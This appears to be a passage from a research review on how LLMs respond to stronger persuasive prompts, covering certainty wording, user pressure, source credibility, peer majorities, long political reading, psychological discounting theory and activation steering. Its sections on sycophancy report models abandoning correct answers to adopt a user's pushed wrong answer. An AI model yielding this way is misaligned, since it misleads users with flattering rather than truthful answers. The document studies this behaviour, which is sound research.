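P₊ is how often the model gives a chosen reference answer, such as "yes", when the sentence favours it, and P₋ is how often it gives that answer when the sentence opposes it. The constant τ (0.000001) prevents division by zero. If a model answers "yes" to 60% of the items with the positive sentence and 30% with the negative one, S is log₁₀ 2, or about 0.30. A score of 0 means the direction of the sentence makes no difference, and a negative score means the model gives an answer less often when the sentence favours it.

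Very high scores exaggerate differences. Mistral Large 3 reached 5.97 on LFQA, which is possible only if it never chose the reference answer when the user opposed it. If it had chosen that answer once in 500 items, its score would have been at most 2.7.

The six models received each strength in four grammatical forms, with 18 combinations of model and dataset for each form. This table shows how often the score rose when "probably" became "certainly".

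| Form | Example | Combinations in which the score rose |
|---|---|---|
| Imperative | "Consider that it is certainly the case." | 14 of 18 |
| Plain statement | "It is certainly the case." | 10 of 18 |
| Question | "Isn't it certainly the case?" | 7 of 18 |
| Statement with a tag | "It is certainly the case, isn't it?" | 2 of 18 |

The effect of imperatives rises at both steps in certainty in only 12 of the 18 combinations, although Bhalla and Gligorić say that it rises across all three levels in every model. Mistral's scores on AITA do rise at both steps, from 0.27 to 0.51 to 0.64. The low-certainty imperative also ends in "will you?", which the stronger ones don't, so the first step changes the grammar as well as the certainty.

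Statements with a tag often have their largest effect at the middle level of certainty. Gemma 3 4B scored 0.62, 1.09 and 0.87 on DebateQA, which means it said "yes" about 4, 12 and 7 times as often with the positive sentence as with the negative one. Twelve of the 18 combinations peak in the middle, so the pattern isn't limited to Gemma. A possible but untested reason is that "certainly" implies the matter is settled while "isn't it?" asks for confirmation, which could make the speaker sound less sure.

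Claude Haiku 4.5 went further on DebateQA, where its average score at high certainty was −0.35. When the prompts were phrased as questions, the score was −0.97, meaning the model said "yes" about a ninth as often after "Isn't it certainly the case?" as after "Isn't it certainly not the case?". Bhalla and Gligorić suggest that a question worded with great certainty may trigger a counter-pressure in the model.

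A simpler explanation is that the model may have answered the added question instead of the original one. "No" could mean "no, it isn't certain", and "yes" could mean "yes, it is certainly not the case". Both replies would lower the score. This confusion is possible only on DebateQA, because the other datasets don't use "yes" and "no" as answers. DebateQA also accounts for 11 of the 13 negative scores in the experiment, and the other two are almost zero. Ten of the 11 come from questions or tags. The experiment also had no condition without an added sentence, so it can't show whether any prompt backfired relative to a baseline.

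The peak that Huang and Zhang found in GPT-5 mini is better established, because they tested both the rise and the fall.

### Pressure

A user can also push harder by repeating a claim, appealing to authority or expressing distress. In *Beyond the Sycophancy Score*, Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026) compared 13 kinds of pressure on eight models with reasoning switched off. Each conversation began with one of 200 questions. The user then pushed for a particular answer three times, more directly each time, ending with "Please, just tell me plainly". If the question had a correct answer, the user pushed for a wrong one.

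Twelve of the thirteen conditions added a sentence before each push. Eight of these sentences used a fallacy, such as claiming that everyone agrees, and four expressed emotions. The thirteenth condition simply repeated the push. The researchers measured adoption, the share of conversations in which the model's last reply endorsed the pushed answer, excluding conversations in which the model had endorsed it before any pressure.

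Plain repetition led to 15.0% adoption, fallacies to 12.9% and emotional appeals to 13.2%. When Yang and colleagues compared the same models on the same questions, fallacies lowered adoption by an average of 3.6 points relative to plain repetition (95% interval 2.3 to 5.1), and emotional appeals lowered it by 3.2 (1.9 to 4.6).

The fallacies in these averages had different effects. Adoption was 17.4% when the user claimed that everyone agreed, but 9.1% when the user said that the model must either agree or not care about helping. When the user combined this ultimatum with a claim of expertise, adoption was 11.7%, compared with 15.9% for the claim of expertise alone. This is the closest the experiment comes to strengthening one kind of pressure, and the stronger version had less effect.

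When a conversation ended with the model endorsing the pushed answer, the model had first endorsed it after the first push in 84.0% of cases, after the second in 9.3% and after the third in 6.6%. In about a fifth of the conversations where a model endorsed the pushed answer after the first or second push, it no longer did so after the third. On questions with a correct answer, the model returned to that answer in only 23% of these cases.

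### Why the task matters more than the tactic

Yang and colleagues divided the questions into task regions by how much work the model must do to check the user's claim and whether agreeing would conflict with a guardrail. The main regions had very different adoption rates.

| Task | How the model could check the claim | Guardrail | Adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common and clinical facts | Recall one fact | A correct answer exists | 1.3% |
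| Shallow logic puzzles | Use one clue | A correct answer exists | 6.4% |
| Deep logic puzzles | Combine 4 to 16 clues | A correct answer exists | 29.7% |
| Quantities nobody has measured | No way to check | Truthfulness | 8.0% |
| Contested policies | No way to check | Neutrality | 13.1% |
| Personal choices | No way to check | None | 77.0% |

The logic puzzles give the cleanest evidence on whether models adopt a pushed answer more often when it is harder to check. Each shallow question had a deep partner with the same puzzle and clues, so only the question and the pushed answer differed. A single clue contradicted the pushed answer to the shallow question. To rule out the pushed answer to the deep question, the model had to combine at least 4, 8, 12 or 16 clues, and the researchers confirmed these minimums with a computer solver. Every model adopted the pushed answer more often on the deep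 questions, and adoption reached 48.0% when the model needed 12 or 16 clues.

A wrong answer can be easy to check even when the problem is hard to solve. A system of equations with eight unknowns is hard to solve, but a model can often reject a wrong solution by substituting it into one equation. Across systems with four, six and eight unknowns, the adoption rate for wrong solutions was only about 6%.

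Much of the yielding on deep puzzles came from models that couldn't solve them. Models adopted the pushed answer in 35.5% of conversations about puzzles they could rarely solve, but in 3.5% when they could usually solve the puzzle. At maximum reasoning, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna solved nearly all the deep puzzles, and their adoption rates fell from 19.2% and 12.5% to zero.

When claims can't be checked, the outcome depends more on how each model was trained. On contested policies, Grok 4.3 endorsed the position being pushed in 0.4% of conversations, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash did so in 51.4%. The same political argument can therefore affect two models very differently.

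To compare the factors, Yang and colleagues fitted a logistic model that predicted adoption from the task region, the language model and the type of pressure. With all three factors, McFadden's R², which measures how much better the predictions are than giving every conversation the same average probability, was 0.523. It fell by 0.485 without the task region and its interactions, by 0.139 without the language model, and by 0.009 without the type of pressure.

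These numbers depend partly on the choice of questions and tactics. The questions range from the capital of France to whether someone should take a bath or a walk, while the tactics differ by a sentence or two before an identical push. The analysis grouped the tactics into only three types, which hides the gap between the ultimatum and the claim that everyone agrees. The result is good evidence that these tactics matter little compared with these questions, but other forms of pressure could matter more.

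### Evidence and claimed expertise

In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) tested whether better evidence has more influence on four models: Claude Opus 5, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.6 Luna. They took multiple-choice questions that the models answered correctly and added a claim that a plausible wrong option was right. In one experiment, they attributed the claim to an independent source described as correct 20%, 50% or 90% of the time, with three wordings for each level. The models adopted the wrong answer more often as the source's stated accuracy rose.

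Bayes' rule predicts a rise like this. Suppose a question has ten options, and a source that errs is equally likely to name any of the nine wrong ones. If the source is correct with probability p, its claim changes the odds of the suggested option against the model's own answer as follows:

new odds = old odds × p / ((1 − p) / 9)

If a model gives its own answer a probability of 90% and the suggested option 5%, the odds of the suggestion against its own answer are 1 to 18. A source with 20% accuracy multiplies these odds by 2.25, giving 1 to 8. A source with 50% accuracy raises them to 1 to 2, and one with 90% accuracy raises them to 4.5 to 1. Only the last source should change the answer. Shapira and colleagues don't claim that models calculate this way, and a rising curve doesn't show that they adjust by the right amount. But in this setting, a stronger prompt gives a model more reason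 to shift toward the suggestion.

The source also mattered when the prompt did not state how accurate it was. Experts, textbooks and other credible sources influenced the models far more than the user's own belief did, and the user's belief influenced them more than an unnamed third party's. When the user and a credible source supported different wrong answers, the models that changed their answer usually gave the source's answer.

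Models that are more easily swayed by users also tend to be more open to evidence. On a mix of questions that the models had first answered correctly or incorrectly, Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time and a credible source's 27% of the time. For Sonnet 5, the figures were 78% and 98%. Shapira and colleagues also set 1,000 weights, chosen to reduce deference to users, to zero in each of two small open models. The models then became less likely to accept claims from reliable sources too, including correct ones. User pressure and evidence therefore seem to act partly through the same parts of a model.

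The results of an earlier experiment seem to conflict with this. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Truth Is Overridden*, gave seven small open models multiple-choice questions in which the user said they believed a wrong answer. The models agreed with the user 63.7% of the time on average. In a further test, users described themselves as beginners, intermediates or advanced experts in the subject. Average agreement was 62.8%, 60.9% and 62.3% respectively, so claiming more expertise barely changed the average. Wang and colleagues reported an effect of at most 4.4% in any model, but their table shows agreement in Pythia 6.9B rising from 51.3% for beginners to 58.5% for experts.

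The two results are easier to reconcile when the expert is someone other than the user. Wang and colleagues also described the same people in the third person, as in "A professor of computer science... and they believe". With this wording, agreement was 6 to 11 points higher for experts than for beginners in the four models trained to follow instructions. This doesn't fit well with their conclusion that the models fail to represent expertise at all. Other people's credentials may affect the models' answers more than what users say about themselves.

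The newer experiment on pressure gives some support to this. When a user claimed twenty years of study, adoption was 15.9%, hardly more than the 15.0% for plain repetition. The comparison is still rough because the experiments used different models, questions and descriptions of expertise.

### The number of people who disagree

Social evidence can be strengthened in much smaller steps. In *When Your AI Agent Succumbs to Peer-Pressure*, Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2025) told Gemini 1.5 Flash that it had previously answered "yes" or "no" to a question about green energy, responsible AI or mandatory vaccination. They then told it how many of its ten peers, from none to all ten, had given the opposite answer and asked for a final answer.

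The share of changed answers followed an S-shaped curve, staying low when few peers disagreed, rising steeply past a threshold and levelling off near 100%. Repeated additions to log-odds produce this shape, and the flat top is a ceiling effect. With 11 levels instead of three, a downturn among the larger majorities should have been fairly easy to see.

The threshold varied with the question and the assigned answer. For green energy, the model dropped a "yes" half the time at 84.9% disagreement when asked what it valued, but at only 62.9% when asked about its attitude, meaning whether it felt positively. Answers to the attitude questions were the hardest to change from "no" to "yes", with a threshold of 92.5%. An experiment that stopped at 80% disagreement would have shown little effect on those answers, and researchers could have mistaken the low part of the curve for a lasting plateau.

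In a smaller test on green energy, GPT-4o mini changed its answers at about 40–50% disagreement. The prompts told both models to take their peers' responses into account, so the curves partly measure instruction-following. A model might respond less to a majority that the user only mentioned.

### Longer reading and longer conversations

In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether reading more political text changes a model's stated positions more. Models answered 51 political survey questions before and after reading conservative or progressive publications. On average, Grok 4 changed 27.2% of its stated positions, GPT-5 changed 13.5% and GPT-OSS-120B changed 6.7%.

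The researchers then had four models read 5,000, 20,000 or 80,000 tokens (words or parts of words) from each of four books. With the two conservative books, the share of changed answers generally kept rising as the reading got longer. With the two progressive books, most changes came early, and answers that hadn't changed by then usually stayed the same.

The models started with mostly progressive answers, so a ceiling effect could explain much of this difference. Geng and colleagues give the same reason for the larger overall shifts from conservative texts. They used two books on each side, chosen for their visible effects, so the difference could also come from the particular books.

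In another test, Geng and colleagues hid the sentences closest in meaning to each survey topic. Grok 4 still changed 83–90% of its answers after reading conservative texts with 10 to 200 of these sentences hidden. When it read only the ten most relevant sentences, it changed 77%. The general outlook of a long text may therefore influence answers on topics the text barely discusses. If so, length partly reflects how strongly a text establishes its outlook, not just how much relevant evidence it contains.

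The same experiment shows that the effect of persuasion can level off on one measure while still growing on another. When one model tried to persuade another over two to ten rounds, the second model's stated beliefs on moral and safety questions changed early and then settled. Its behaviour, measured by the actions it chose in related tasks, kept changing as the conversation grew longer. Political questionnaires measure only stated positions, so a flat curve on them doesn't rule out further changes in the model's behaviour.

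### Rising, flat and peaked curves

*StressPrompt* (2024) had earlier found an inverted U in task performance, rather than in opinions. Models performed best when the prompt suggested moderate stress, and worse when it suggested low or high stress. The two curves don't need the same explanation, because a fall in task performance can mean that a model is making more mistakes, while a fall in persuasion can mean that it is making fewer.

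| Shape | What became stronger |
|---|---|
| Rising | A source's stated accuracy (Shapira and colleagues); the share of disagreeing peers, up to a ceiling (Mehdizadeh and Hilbert); certainty in most imperatives (Bhalla and Gligorić); the length of conservative reading (Geng and colleagues) |
| Flat or nearly flat | A user's claimed expertise (Wang and colleagues); added fallacies and emotional appeals, with a slight fall (Yang and colleagues); the length of progressive reading after an early shift (Geng and colleagues) |
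| Peaked | Certainty in most statements with a tag (Bhalla and Gligorić); a user's certainty about moral stories in GPT-5 mini (Huang and Zhang); stress, for task performance (*StressPrompt*) |

The clearest rises occur when the stronger prompt contains more information about which answer is right. A source that is correct 90% of the time deserves more trust than one that is correct 50% of the time, and nine dissenting peers are usually better evidence than three. Flat curves have at least two causes. A user's unsupported claim of expertise may add little information, and there may be no answers left for a progressive book to change.

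Both peaks in agreement involve how certain the user sounds. A user who says "certainly" instead of "probably" makes a stronger claim without adding evidence, so a model could reject the stronger claim even if it would have accepted the weaker one. This is a plausible but untested explanation for the fall in agreement at the highest level of certainty. Odd wording at that level could also cause the fall, though this is less likely for statements with a tag, because their middle peak appears in all three datasets.

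The level 3 political personas sound more certain than the milder ones, which could have contributed to their weaker effect on economics. Certainty alone is a doubtful explanation for the weaker effect of the radical leftist persona, however, because a persona prompt is an instruction, and the imperative is the closest of the four grammatical forms to one. Greater certainty increased the effect more often with imperatives than with the other forms. The comparison is only suggestive, since "Consider that" is a much weaker instruction than a system prompt that assigns an identity.

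## Why an extreme claim may carry less weight

A more extreme message argues for a larger change of opinion, but its audience may also believe it less. Someone who argues for a 100% tax on large inheritances seeks a bigger change than someone who argues for 45%, and will probably be less convincing. If belief drops fast enough as messages become more extreme, the more extreme message has the smaller effect. Psychologists developed this discounting explanation for human opinions in the 1950s and 1960s, and it predicts fairly exactly where a response curve should turn down.

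### How discounting bends the curve

Let d be the distance between the audience's present view and the position the message argues for. Let the weight be the share of that distance the audience actually moves, so that the shift is d times the weight. In the simplest version of discounting, the weight falls in a straight line from 1 at no distance to zero at some distance D:

shift = d(1 − d/D)

The slope of this curve is 1 − 2d/D, which is positive until d reaches D/2 and negative after that. The shift therefore peaks at D/2, where it equals D/4. With D = 80, messages at distances of 20, 40 and 60 produce shifts of 15, 20 and 15.

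A falling weight doesn't always produce a peak. These three rules agree at a distance of 40 and differ elsewhere.

| Weight | Shift at 20 | Shift at 40 | Shift at 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0.5 | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| 40 / (40 + d) | 13.3 | 20 | 24 |
| 1 − d/80 | 15 | 20 | 15 |

Under the second rule, the weight falls at every step, but the shift keeps growing and slowly levels off. The shift shrinks only when the weight falls by a larger factor than the distance rises. Going from 40 to 60 multiplies the distance by 1.5, so the weight has to drop by more than a third for the shift to shrink.

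Discounting an extreme claim can be rational. Suppose a reader thinks the maximum dose of a drug is 30 mg, but gives 45 mg a 20% chance of being right and 300 mg a 0.1% chance. A reference document is correct 90% of the time, and when it is wrong, it is equally likely to show any of ten other figures. By Bayes' rule, seeing a dose in the document multiplies the odds that it is right by 0.9 / 0.01 = 90. If the document gives 45 mg, the reader should be about 96% sure that it is right. If it gives 300 mg, the reader should be only about 8% sure, because a misprint is more likely. If the document were correct 99% of the time, the 8% would rise to about 50%, so a more reliable source can make an extreme claim more believable.

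### Latitudes of acceptance and rejection

Social judgment theory applies this idea to people. Sherif (1960), in *Some Needed Concepts in the Study of Social Attitudes*, argued that a single score can't describe a person's attitude, because two people with the same favourite position may differ in what else they would tolerate. A person's latitude of acceptance contains the position they like best and any others they find acceptable. Their latitude of rejection contains the positions they find objectionable. Later writers call the remaining positions the latitude of non-commitment.

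Sherif and several colleagues measured these latitudes in 406 students in the month before the 1956 American presidential election. The students sorted nine statements, ranging from the view that a Republican victory was absolutely essential to the view that a Democratic one was. Most strongly partisan students rejected more statements than they accepted, while moderates showed no pronounced tendency to do so. In the formula, committed people probably have a smaller D.

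The theory predicts that people see a message close to their latitude of acceptance as closer to their own view than it is, which makes them easier to influence. It also predicts that they see a distant message as even more distant and may become more uncompromising. Sherif drew partly on an experiment about prohibition in Oklahoma, published with Carl Hovland and O. J. Harvey in 1957. Moderates and people with extreme views judged the same middle-of-the-road message differently. The experiment is evidence about how people perceive a message, but Sherif only suspected that the same process explains why propaganda sometimes backfires.

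The theory's backfire effect remains disputed. Chau, Wong and colleagues (2014) note in *Social Judgment Theory Based Model On Opinion Formation, Polarization And Evolution* that some psychologists doubt the effect exists, and that where it does appear, it is usually smaller than the ordinary shift towards a message. According to their summary, the most persuasive message lies near the outer edge of what a person accepts.

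In Chau and colleagues' simulation, discounting can end a shift abruptly instead of reducing it gradually. In one setting, two simulated people whose opinions differ by less than 25 points on a 100-point scale each move a fifth of the way towards the other. Between 25 and 90 points apart they don't move, and beyond 90 they move slightly away from each other. A message 24 points away would produce a shift of 4.8 points, and one 26 points away would produce none. The researchers chose these numbers to study how groups polarise, so the numbers are not estimates of human behaviour.

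### What a more credible source does

If a trusted source makes distant claims more believable, D should be larger. When D is 80, claims at distances of 20, 40 and 60 produce shifts of 15, 20 and 15. Raising D to 120 changes these shifts to 16.7, 26.7 and 30, which moves the peak from 40 to 60. Credibility could instead scale the weight equally at every distance. With D at 80, halving the weight would produce shifts of 7.5, 10 and 7.5, and the peak would stay at 40. Evidence that people listen more to experts therefore doesn't show that expertise moves the peak.

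There is good evidence that people give more weight to advice when the adviser seems better. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) combined 129 datasets with 17,296 participants, who made an estimate, received advice and could then revise their estimate. On average, they moved 32% of the way toward the advice when the description of the adviser suggested low-quality advice, 37% when it was neutral and 48% when it suggested high quality. These averages don't show how the weight varies with the distance between the advice and the initial estimate.

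Aronson, Turner and Carlsmith (1963), in *Communicator credibility and communication discrepancy as determinants of opinion change*, tested how opinion change depends on both a source's credibility and the distance between its position and the reader's. According to cognitive dissonance theory, people try to reduce the discomfort of conflicting thoughts, so a reader who disagrees with a source can change their opinion or think less of the source. When a moderately credible source takes a very distant position, thinking less of the source is easier than changing one's opinion, so opinion change should peak at a moderate distance. With a highly credible source, it should keep rising as distance grows. In the experiment, opinion change for the highly credible source rose significantly between small and moderate distances and did not fall significantly at large ones.

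*The comparative statics and dynamics of beliefs* (2008) found a similar difference in an experiment that recorded 95 participants' changing beliefs every 77 milliseconds. On the topic of criminal sentencing, a more distant message from a highly credible source always produced a larger change, but the curve was non-monotonic when the source had low credibility. This fits a D that grows with credibility, if the peak for the credible source lay beyond the most distant message in the experiment.

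Not every discounting model predicts such an orderly movement of the peak. Allahverdyan and Galstyan (2014), in *Opinion Dynamics with Confirmation Bias*, represent an opinion as probabilities over possible positions. If a person gives a position probability p and the persuader gives it q, the revised probability is proportional to

√(p × (εp + (1 − ε)q))

where ε is the weight the person puts on their own view. Take someone who is split evenly between a 20% and a 40% tax and has completely ruled out 100%. With ε = 0.5, a persuader who is certain of 40% raises that option from 50% to 63%. A persuader who is certain of 100% changes nothing, because p is zero for that option and multiplying by it removes the persuader's influence.

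When opinions are bell-shaped distributions, the overall change in this model is largest at a middle distance. A lower ε can represent a more credible source, but lowering ε does not move the peak steadily in one direction. So a peak at a greater distance for a more credible source would support the simpler version of discounting, but the absence of that shift would not rule out every version.

### People often show no peak

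Several human experiments found no downturn. In the doctoral thesis *Models of Attitude Change in the Passive Communication Paradigm* (Cohen, 1971), participants formed impressions of five fictional people and then watched each one describe the others. Participants' attitudes moved a constant fraction of the distance to the position in the message, whether they liked or disliked the speaker. Cohen noted that this result could fit social judgment theory if the participants didn't care much about the subject, which is plausible for fictional strangers.

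In *Discrepancy and Disliking Do Not Induce Negative Opinion Shifts*, Takács, Flache and Mäs (2016) report two experiments in which opinion shifts increased linearly with the distance between opinions. Neither a large disagreement nor dislike of the other person made people shift away from that person's opinion.

Research on advice helps explain why the literature looks divided. In *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement* (2022), people revised their estimates of a risk after seeing an algorithm's estimate. They gave the advice less weight the further it was from their own estimate, but the size of their revisions rose over the whole range, as in the second row of the table above. A researcher would therefore report discounting if they measured only the weight, but not if they measured only the size of the revisions.

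Distant advice does not always receive less weight than close advice. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* (2024) lists earlier experiments in which it received less, more or equal weight. The human evidence makes a peak possible, especially when the source is weak, but gives no reason to expect one by default.

### Documents with altered facts

Language models also discount distant claims, at least about facts. In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) gave six models 1,294 questions about drug doses, sports records, news, dates, names and places. Each model answered once from memory and once with a document that contained the answer. The researchers then changed the document's answer by graded amounts. They multiplied doses, records and news figures by ten factors between 0.1 and 10, and moved dates by up to a century. They made slight, significant or comical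 changes to names and places, so that "Bob Green" might become "Rob Greene" or "Blob Lawnface".

The six models, all now old, often adopted the document's answer even when it was wrong and their own was right. Claude Opus did so in 31% of such cases and GPT-3.5 in 63%. But the models adopted the document's answer less often the further it was from their own. They also did so less often when they had given their own answer a high probability, much as committed people have narrower latitudes of acceptance.

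In one example, GPT-4o answered from memory that the maximum daily dose of the drug olanzapine for agitation was 20 mg. The correct figure was 30 mg.

| Dose in the document | GPT-4o's answer | Shift from its own answer |
|---|---|---|
| 3 mg | 20 mg | 0 |
| 12 mg | 20 mg | 0 |
| 30 mg | 30 mg | 10 |
| 45 mg | 45 mg | 25 |
| 300 mg | 20 mg | 0 |

From 30 mg upwards, the shift rises and then drops to zero, as discounting predicts. The low doses fit less well. The model rejected the document's figure at 12 mg but adopted it at 45 mg, even though 12 mg was closer to the model's own answer, so distance from that answer is only a rough guide to whether a model will accept a claim.

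The average shift in a model's answers can grow even as the adoption rate falls. When a model either adopts the document's figure or keeps its own, the average shift is the adoption rate times the distance between the two figures. If a model's own figure for a dose is 30 mg, a document figure of 60 mg is 30 mg away and one of 300 mg is 270 mg away, nine times as far. The higher figure then produces a smaller average shift only if its adoption rate is less than a ninth of the lower figure's. On a logarithmic scale, the higher figure is 3.3 times as far away, and its adoption rate would need to be below 30% of the lower figure's. Wu and colleagues report how often models adopt the altered answer, not the average shift, so their downward lines don't establish that more extreme claims move answers less on average.

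Whether this discounting reverses the effect of a more extreme claim also depends on how the model turns its probabilities into answers. In the earlier example, a document saying 45 mg deserved 96% confidence and one saying 300 mg deserved 8%. A model that always gave the most probable answer would shift by 15 mg for the first document and not at all for the second. A model that adopted each document's figure with exactly those probabilities would shift by an average of 14 mg for the first and 22 mg for the second, so the more extreme claim would still have the larger effect.

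### Plausible and implausible conflicts

More recent work separates a claim's plausibility from its conflict with what a model has learned. In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) first identified answers that a model gave consistently across several wordings of a question. They then showed the model a passage that agreed with its answer, one that gave a plausible alternative, or one that gave an absurd alternative. If a model attributes the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars, to a boulder, the plausible passage might attribute them to the planet's gravity and the absurd one to a dance party.

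In one task, the models had to ignore the passage and answer from their own knowledge. GPT-5.2, the newest of the six models tested, gave the expected answer 89.2% of the time with an agreeing passage, 33.7% with a plausible conflicting one and 71.8% with an absurd one. Compared with the agreeing passage, the plausible one lowered this rate by 55.5 points and the absurd one by 17.4. Stricter or looser instructions changed the overall accuracy but not the order of the three conditions.

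This is strong evidence that an unbelievable claim has less influence on a current model than a believable one. It isn't enough to draw a response curve, because the study has only two levels of conflict and no measure of the distance between them. Some of the gap could also come from differences in the writing, since Sun and colleagues took the plausible passages from existing datasets and had GPT-4o write the absurd ones.

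The evidence on opinions is less direct. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) used posts from a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their view and publicly mark the replies that succeed. Eight models played the original poster and judged whether each reply had changed their mind. Replies that shared fewer words with the original post were less likely to persuade the models (odds ratio 0.91) but more likely to persuade the real posters (1.15). The models also gave more weight than people did to signs of credibility, such as expertise or personal experience.

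A reply with different vocabulary may be raising a new consideration, so this result does not measure how far apart two opinions are. It is still a reason not to assume that the human curves apply to models.

### Is there anything to disbelieve in a persona?

The documents and replies in these experiments contain claims that a model can accept or reject, whereas a persona prompt is an instruction. A model can answer as someone who thinks all wealth is theft without treating that view as true. If the model is only following the instruction, an extreme doctrine should be no harder to act out than a moderate one, provided the model can work out how such a person would answer.

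The results from Bućan and colleagues also fit discounting poorly. Most of their models started left of centre, so if weight depended only on distance, the right-wing persona should have carried less weight than the left-wing one. Instead, the models moved roughly 80% of the available distance in both directions.

The formula makes the mismatch clearer, because a weight of 0.8 at a distance of 40 implies that D is 200, which puts the peak at a distance of 100. A model that starts at 60 can't move more than 60 points in either direction, so it should never reach the peak. These are averages, and a single model could behave differently. Grok 4.3, which started right of centre and farthest from the left-wing end, did retreat under the radical leftist persona, as discounting would predict. But four of the six models that started closer to that end also retreated.

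Still, models don't fully separate instructions from learned beliefs. In another task, Sun and colleagues told the models to answer questions using only the passage. All six models did worse when the passage conflicted with their knowledge, and GPT-5.2 scored about 31 points lower with an absurd passage than with one that agreed with what it knew. Conflict made little difference when the models only had to copy out the relevant sentence. Playing a persona is more like answering questions than copying, because the model has to work out answers that the prompt doesn't contain, and its usual views could affect them.

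An extreme prompt may also have less effect because its character, rather than its doctrine, is implausible. Bigelow and colleagues describe a prompt as evidence about which persona to produce, with more evidence needed for a persona that was unlikely to begin with. If the revolutionary leftist reads like a caricature, the model may produce a more ordinary leftist. Researchers could test this by adding biographical details that make the revolutionary more believable while leaving the doctrine unchanged. If the retreat then shrank or disappeared, the character's implausibility would be a good explanation for it.

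### Looking for a peak that moves

The most distinctive prediction concerns the source. Suppose a model prefers a 30% inheritance tax, and a message argues for 50%, 70% or 90%. With D = 80 for an anonymous poster and D = 120 for a respected economist, the formula gives these answers:

| Rate in the message | After the anonymous poster | After the economist |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 45% | 46.7% |
| 70% | 50% | 56.7% |
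| 90% | 45% | 60% |

The poster's influence peaks at a proposed rate of 70% and the economist's at 90%. A ceiling effect would instead flatten both curves near the same answer, and a guardrail triggered by radical proposals should start to act at about the same rate whoever makes them. Shapira and colleagues have shown that models give more weight to sources described as more accurate, but they did not vary how far the claim was from the model's own answer.

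Discounting can also be tested with a model that has a different starting point. If that model prefers a 50% tax and has the same D of 80, the anonymous poster's influence should peak at a proposed rate of 90% instead of 70%. A guardrail against radical proposals would not cause this shift, because it would depend on the proposals themselves rather than on their distance from the model's own view.

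The same experiment could include a persona condition, in which the model plays a supporter of each of the three rates in turn. If the curve turned down for the poster's arguments but kept rising for the personas, discounting would explain how models respond to persuasion but not the retreat under the radical leftist persona.

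## The trained range and behaviour beyond it

A radical persona might also weaken a model's left-wing answers because the model had little training at that extreme. A model's trained range is the set of positions or internal states for which training gave it reliable behaviour. Bućan and colleagues suggest that a prompt could push a model past this range, where a stronger prompt would have less effect or even reverse the shift. They say their results are compatible with this idea but don't claim to have shown it.

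Most of the evidence comes from activation steering, in which researchers change a model's internal state directly instead of changing its prompt. Very strong steering does break models, but it is much less certain that a radical prompt does.

### Three meanings of "trained range"

The trained range can mean the positions common in the training text. That text contains many arguments for higher taxes, but probably few questionnaires filled in by people who want to abolish private wealth. When a model plays such a person, it may give more common left-wing answers instead.

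The trained range can also mean the internal states that later layers can decode. A model processes text in a series of layers, each of which passes long lists of numbers, called activations, to the next. The later layers learned to work with the activations that real text produces. If they receive very different activations, the output may become garbled or irrelevant.

Finally, "trained range" can mean the outputs that post-training rewarded. After a model has learned to predict text, post-training makes it more helpful and steers it away from certain outputs. A model may represent a radical position well and decode it without trouble, yet rarely produce it because of limits set by post-training, such as guardrails.

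These limits should have different effects on the model's outputs. A lack of training text should lead to more conventional answers, undecodable states should lead to errors, and a limit from post-training should lead to fluent answers that stop short of the extreme.

### Ideology as a direction

A linear representation of ideology is a direction in a model's activations along which political positions line up from left to right. If one exists, a researcher can estimate a passage's political position by multiplying each activation by a fixed weight and adding the results.

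Kim, Evans and Schein (2025), in *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, looked for such a direction in three small chat models. They asked each model for a statement by each of 552 American politicians, the president and the members of the 2019–2021 Congress, and recorded the activations of every attention head, a component that carries information between parts of the text. For each head, they fitted a linear probe, a weighted sum of its activations, to predict the politician's position on a standard left–right scale derived from votes in Congress.

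The best head in each model ranked politicians left out of the fitting with a rank correlation of about 0.85, compared with about 0.15 when Kim and colleagues shuffled the politicians' scores. More flexible, non-linear probes did little or no better, which supports the idea of a linear direction. The linear probes also predicted the slant of 400 news outlets, with correlations of 0.72 to 0.80, so the models had probably not just memorised the politicians' scores.

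Kim and colleagues then used the probe weights to steer the models:

new activation = old activation + m × s × w

Here w stands for the probe's weights, s for the usual spread of the head's activations and m for the steering strength. They raised m from −30 to 30 in steps of 10, applied the change to between 16 and 96 heads at once, and generated 1,134 short essays on nine issues such as immigration and gun control. GPT-4o rated the slant of each essay. Its ratings had closely matched those of ten human raters on a sample.

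The essays became more conservative as m rose. The correlation between m and the rated slant was 0.61 in Llama 2 and about 0.4 in Mistral and Vicuna. When m was above 30 or below -30, the text was incoherent or incomplete, so Kim and colleagues excluded those values and did not measure whether the slant reversed there.

The direction also covers a limited range of political views because it was fitted to members of Congress, few of whom would call all wealth theft. Revolutionaries may differ from reformers along some other direction, in which case the radical leftist persona wouldn't necessarily push a model further along this one.

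*The Neutral Mask* (2026) describes a similar direction in the newer Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, based on 190,491 tweets by members of Congress. At one middle layer, a random Republican tweet scores as more Republican than a random Democratic one about 93.5% of the time. The study concludes that alignment training leaves this partisan structure intact. A model could therefore keep a wide internal range of positions even if post-training narrowed the range it expresses.

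### How activation steering works

A common form of steering builds its vector from two sets of prompts instead of a probe:

1. Write prompts that bring out a trait, and others that bring out its opposite.
2. Run the model on both sets and record the activations at one layer.
3. Average the activations for each set and subtract one average from the other. The difference is the steering vector.
4. While the model writes new text, multiply the vector by a strength m and add it to that layer's activations.
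5. Repeat with larger values of m to draw a response curve.

A researcher can raise m without changing the prompt, which solves one problem with the political personas. But the same value of m can affect models differently, so a strength of 4 may barely change one model's output and ruin another's.

Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, tested this method on Llama 3.1 8B with 50 behaviours, including personality traits, writing styles, stock characters such as pirates, and public figures such as Marie Curie. They varied the strength from 1 to 20 and had GPT-4.1 score the answers for the trait, coherence and relevance to the question.

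Trait scores peaked at low to moderate steering strengths and then fell. Coherence and relevance fell throughout and approached zero at high strengths. A few behaviours, mostly related to formatting, benefited from stronger steering.

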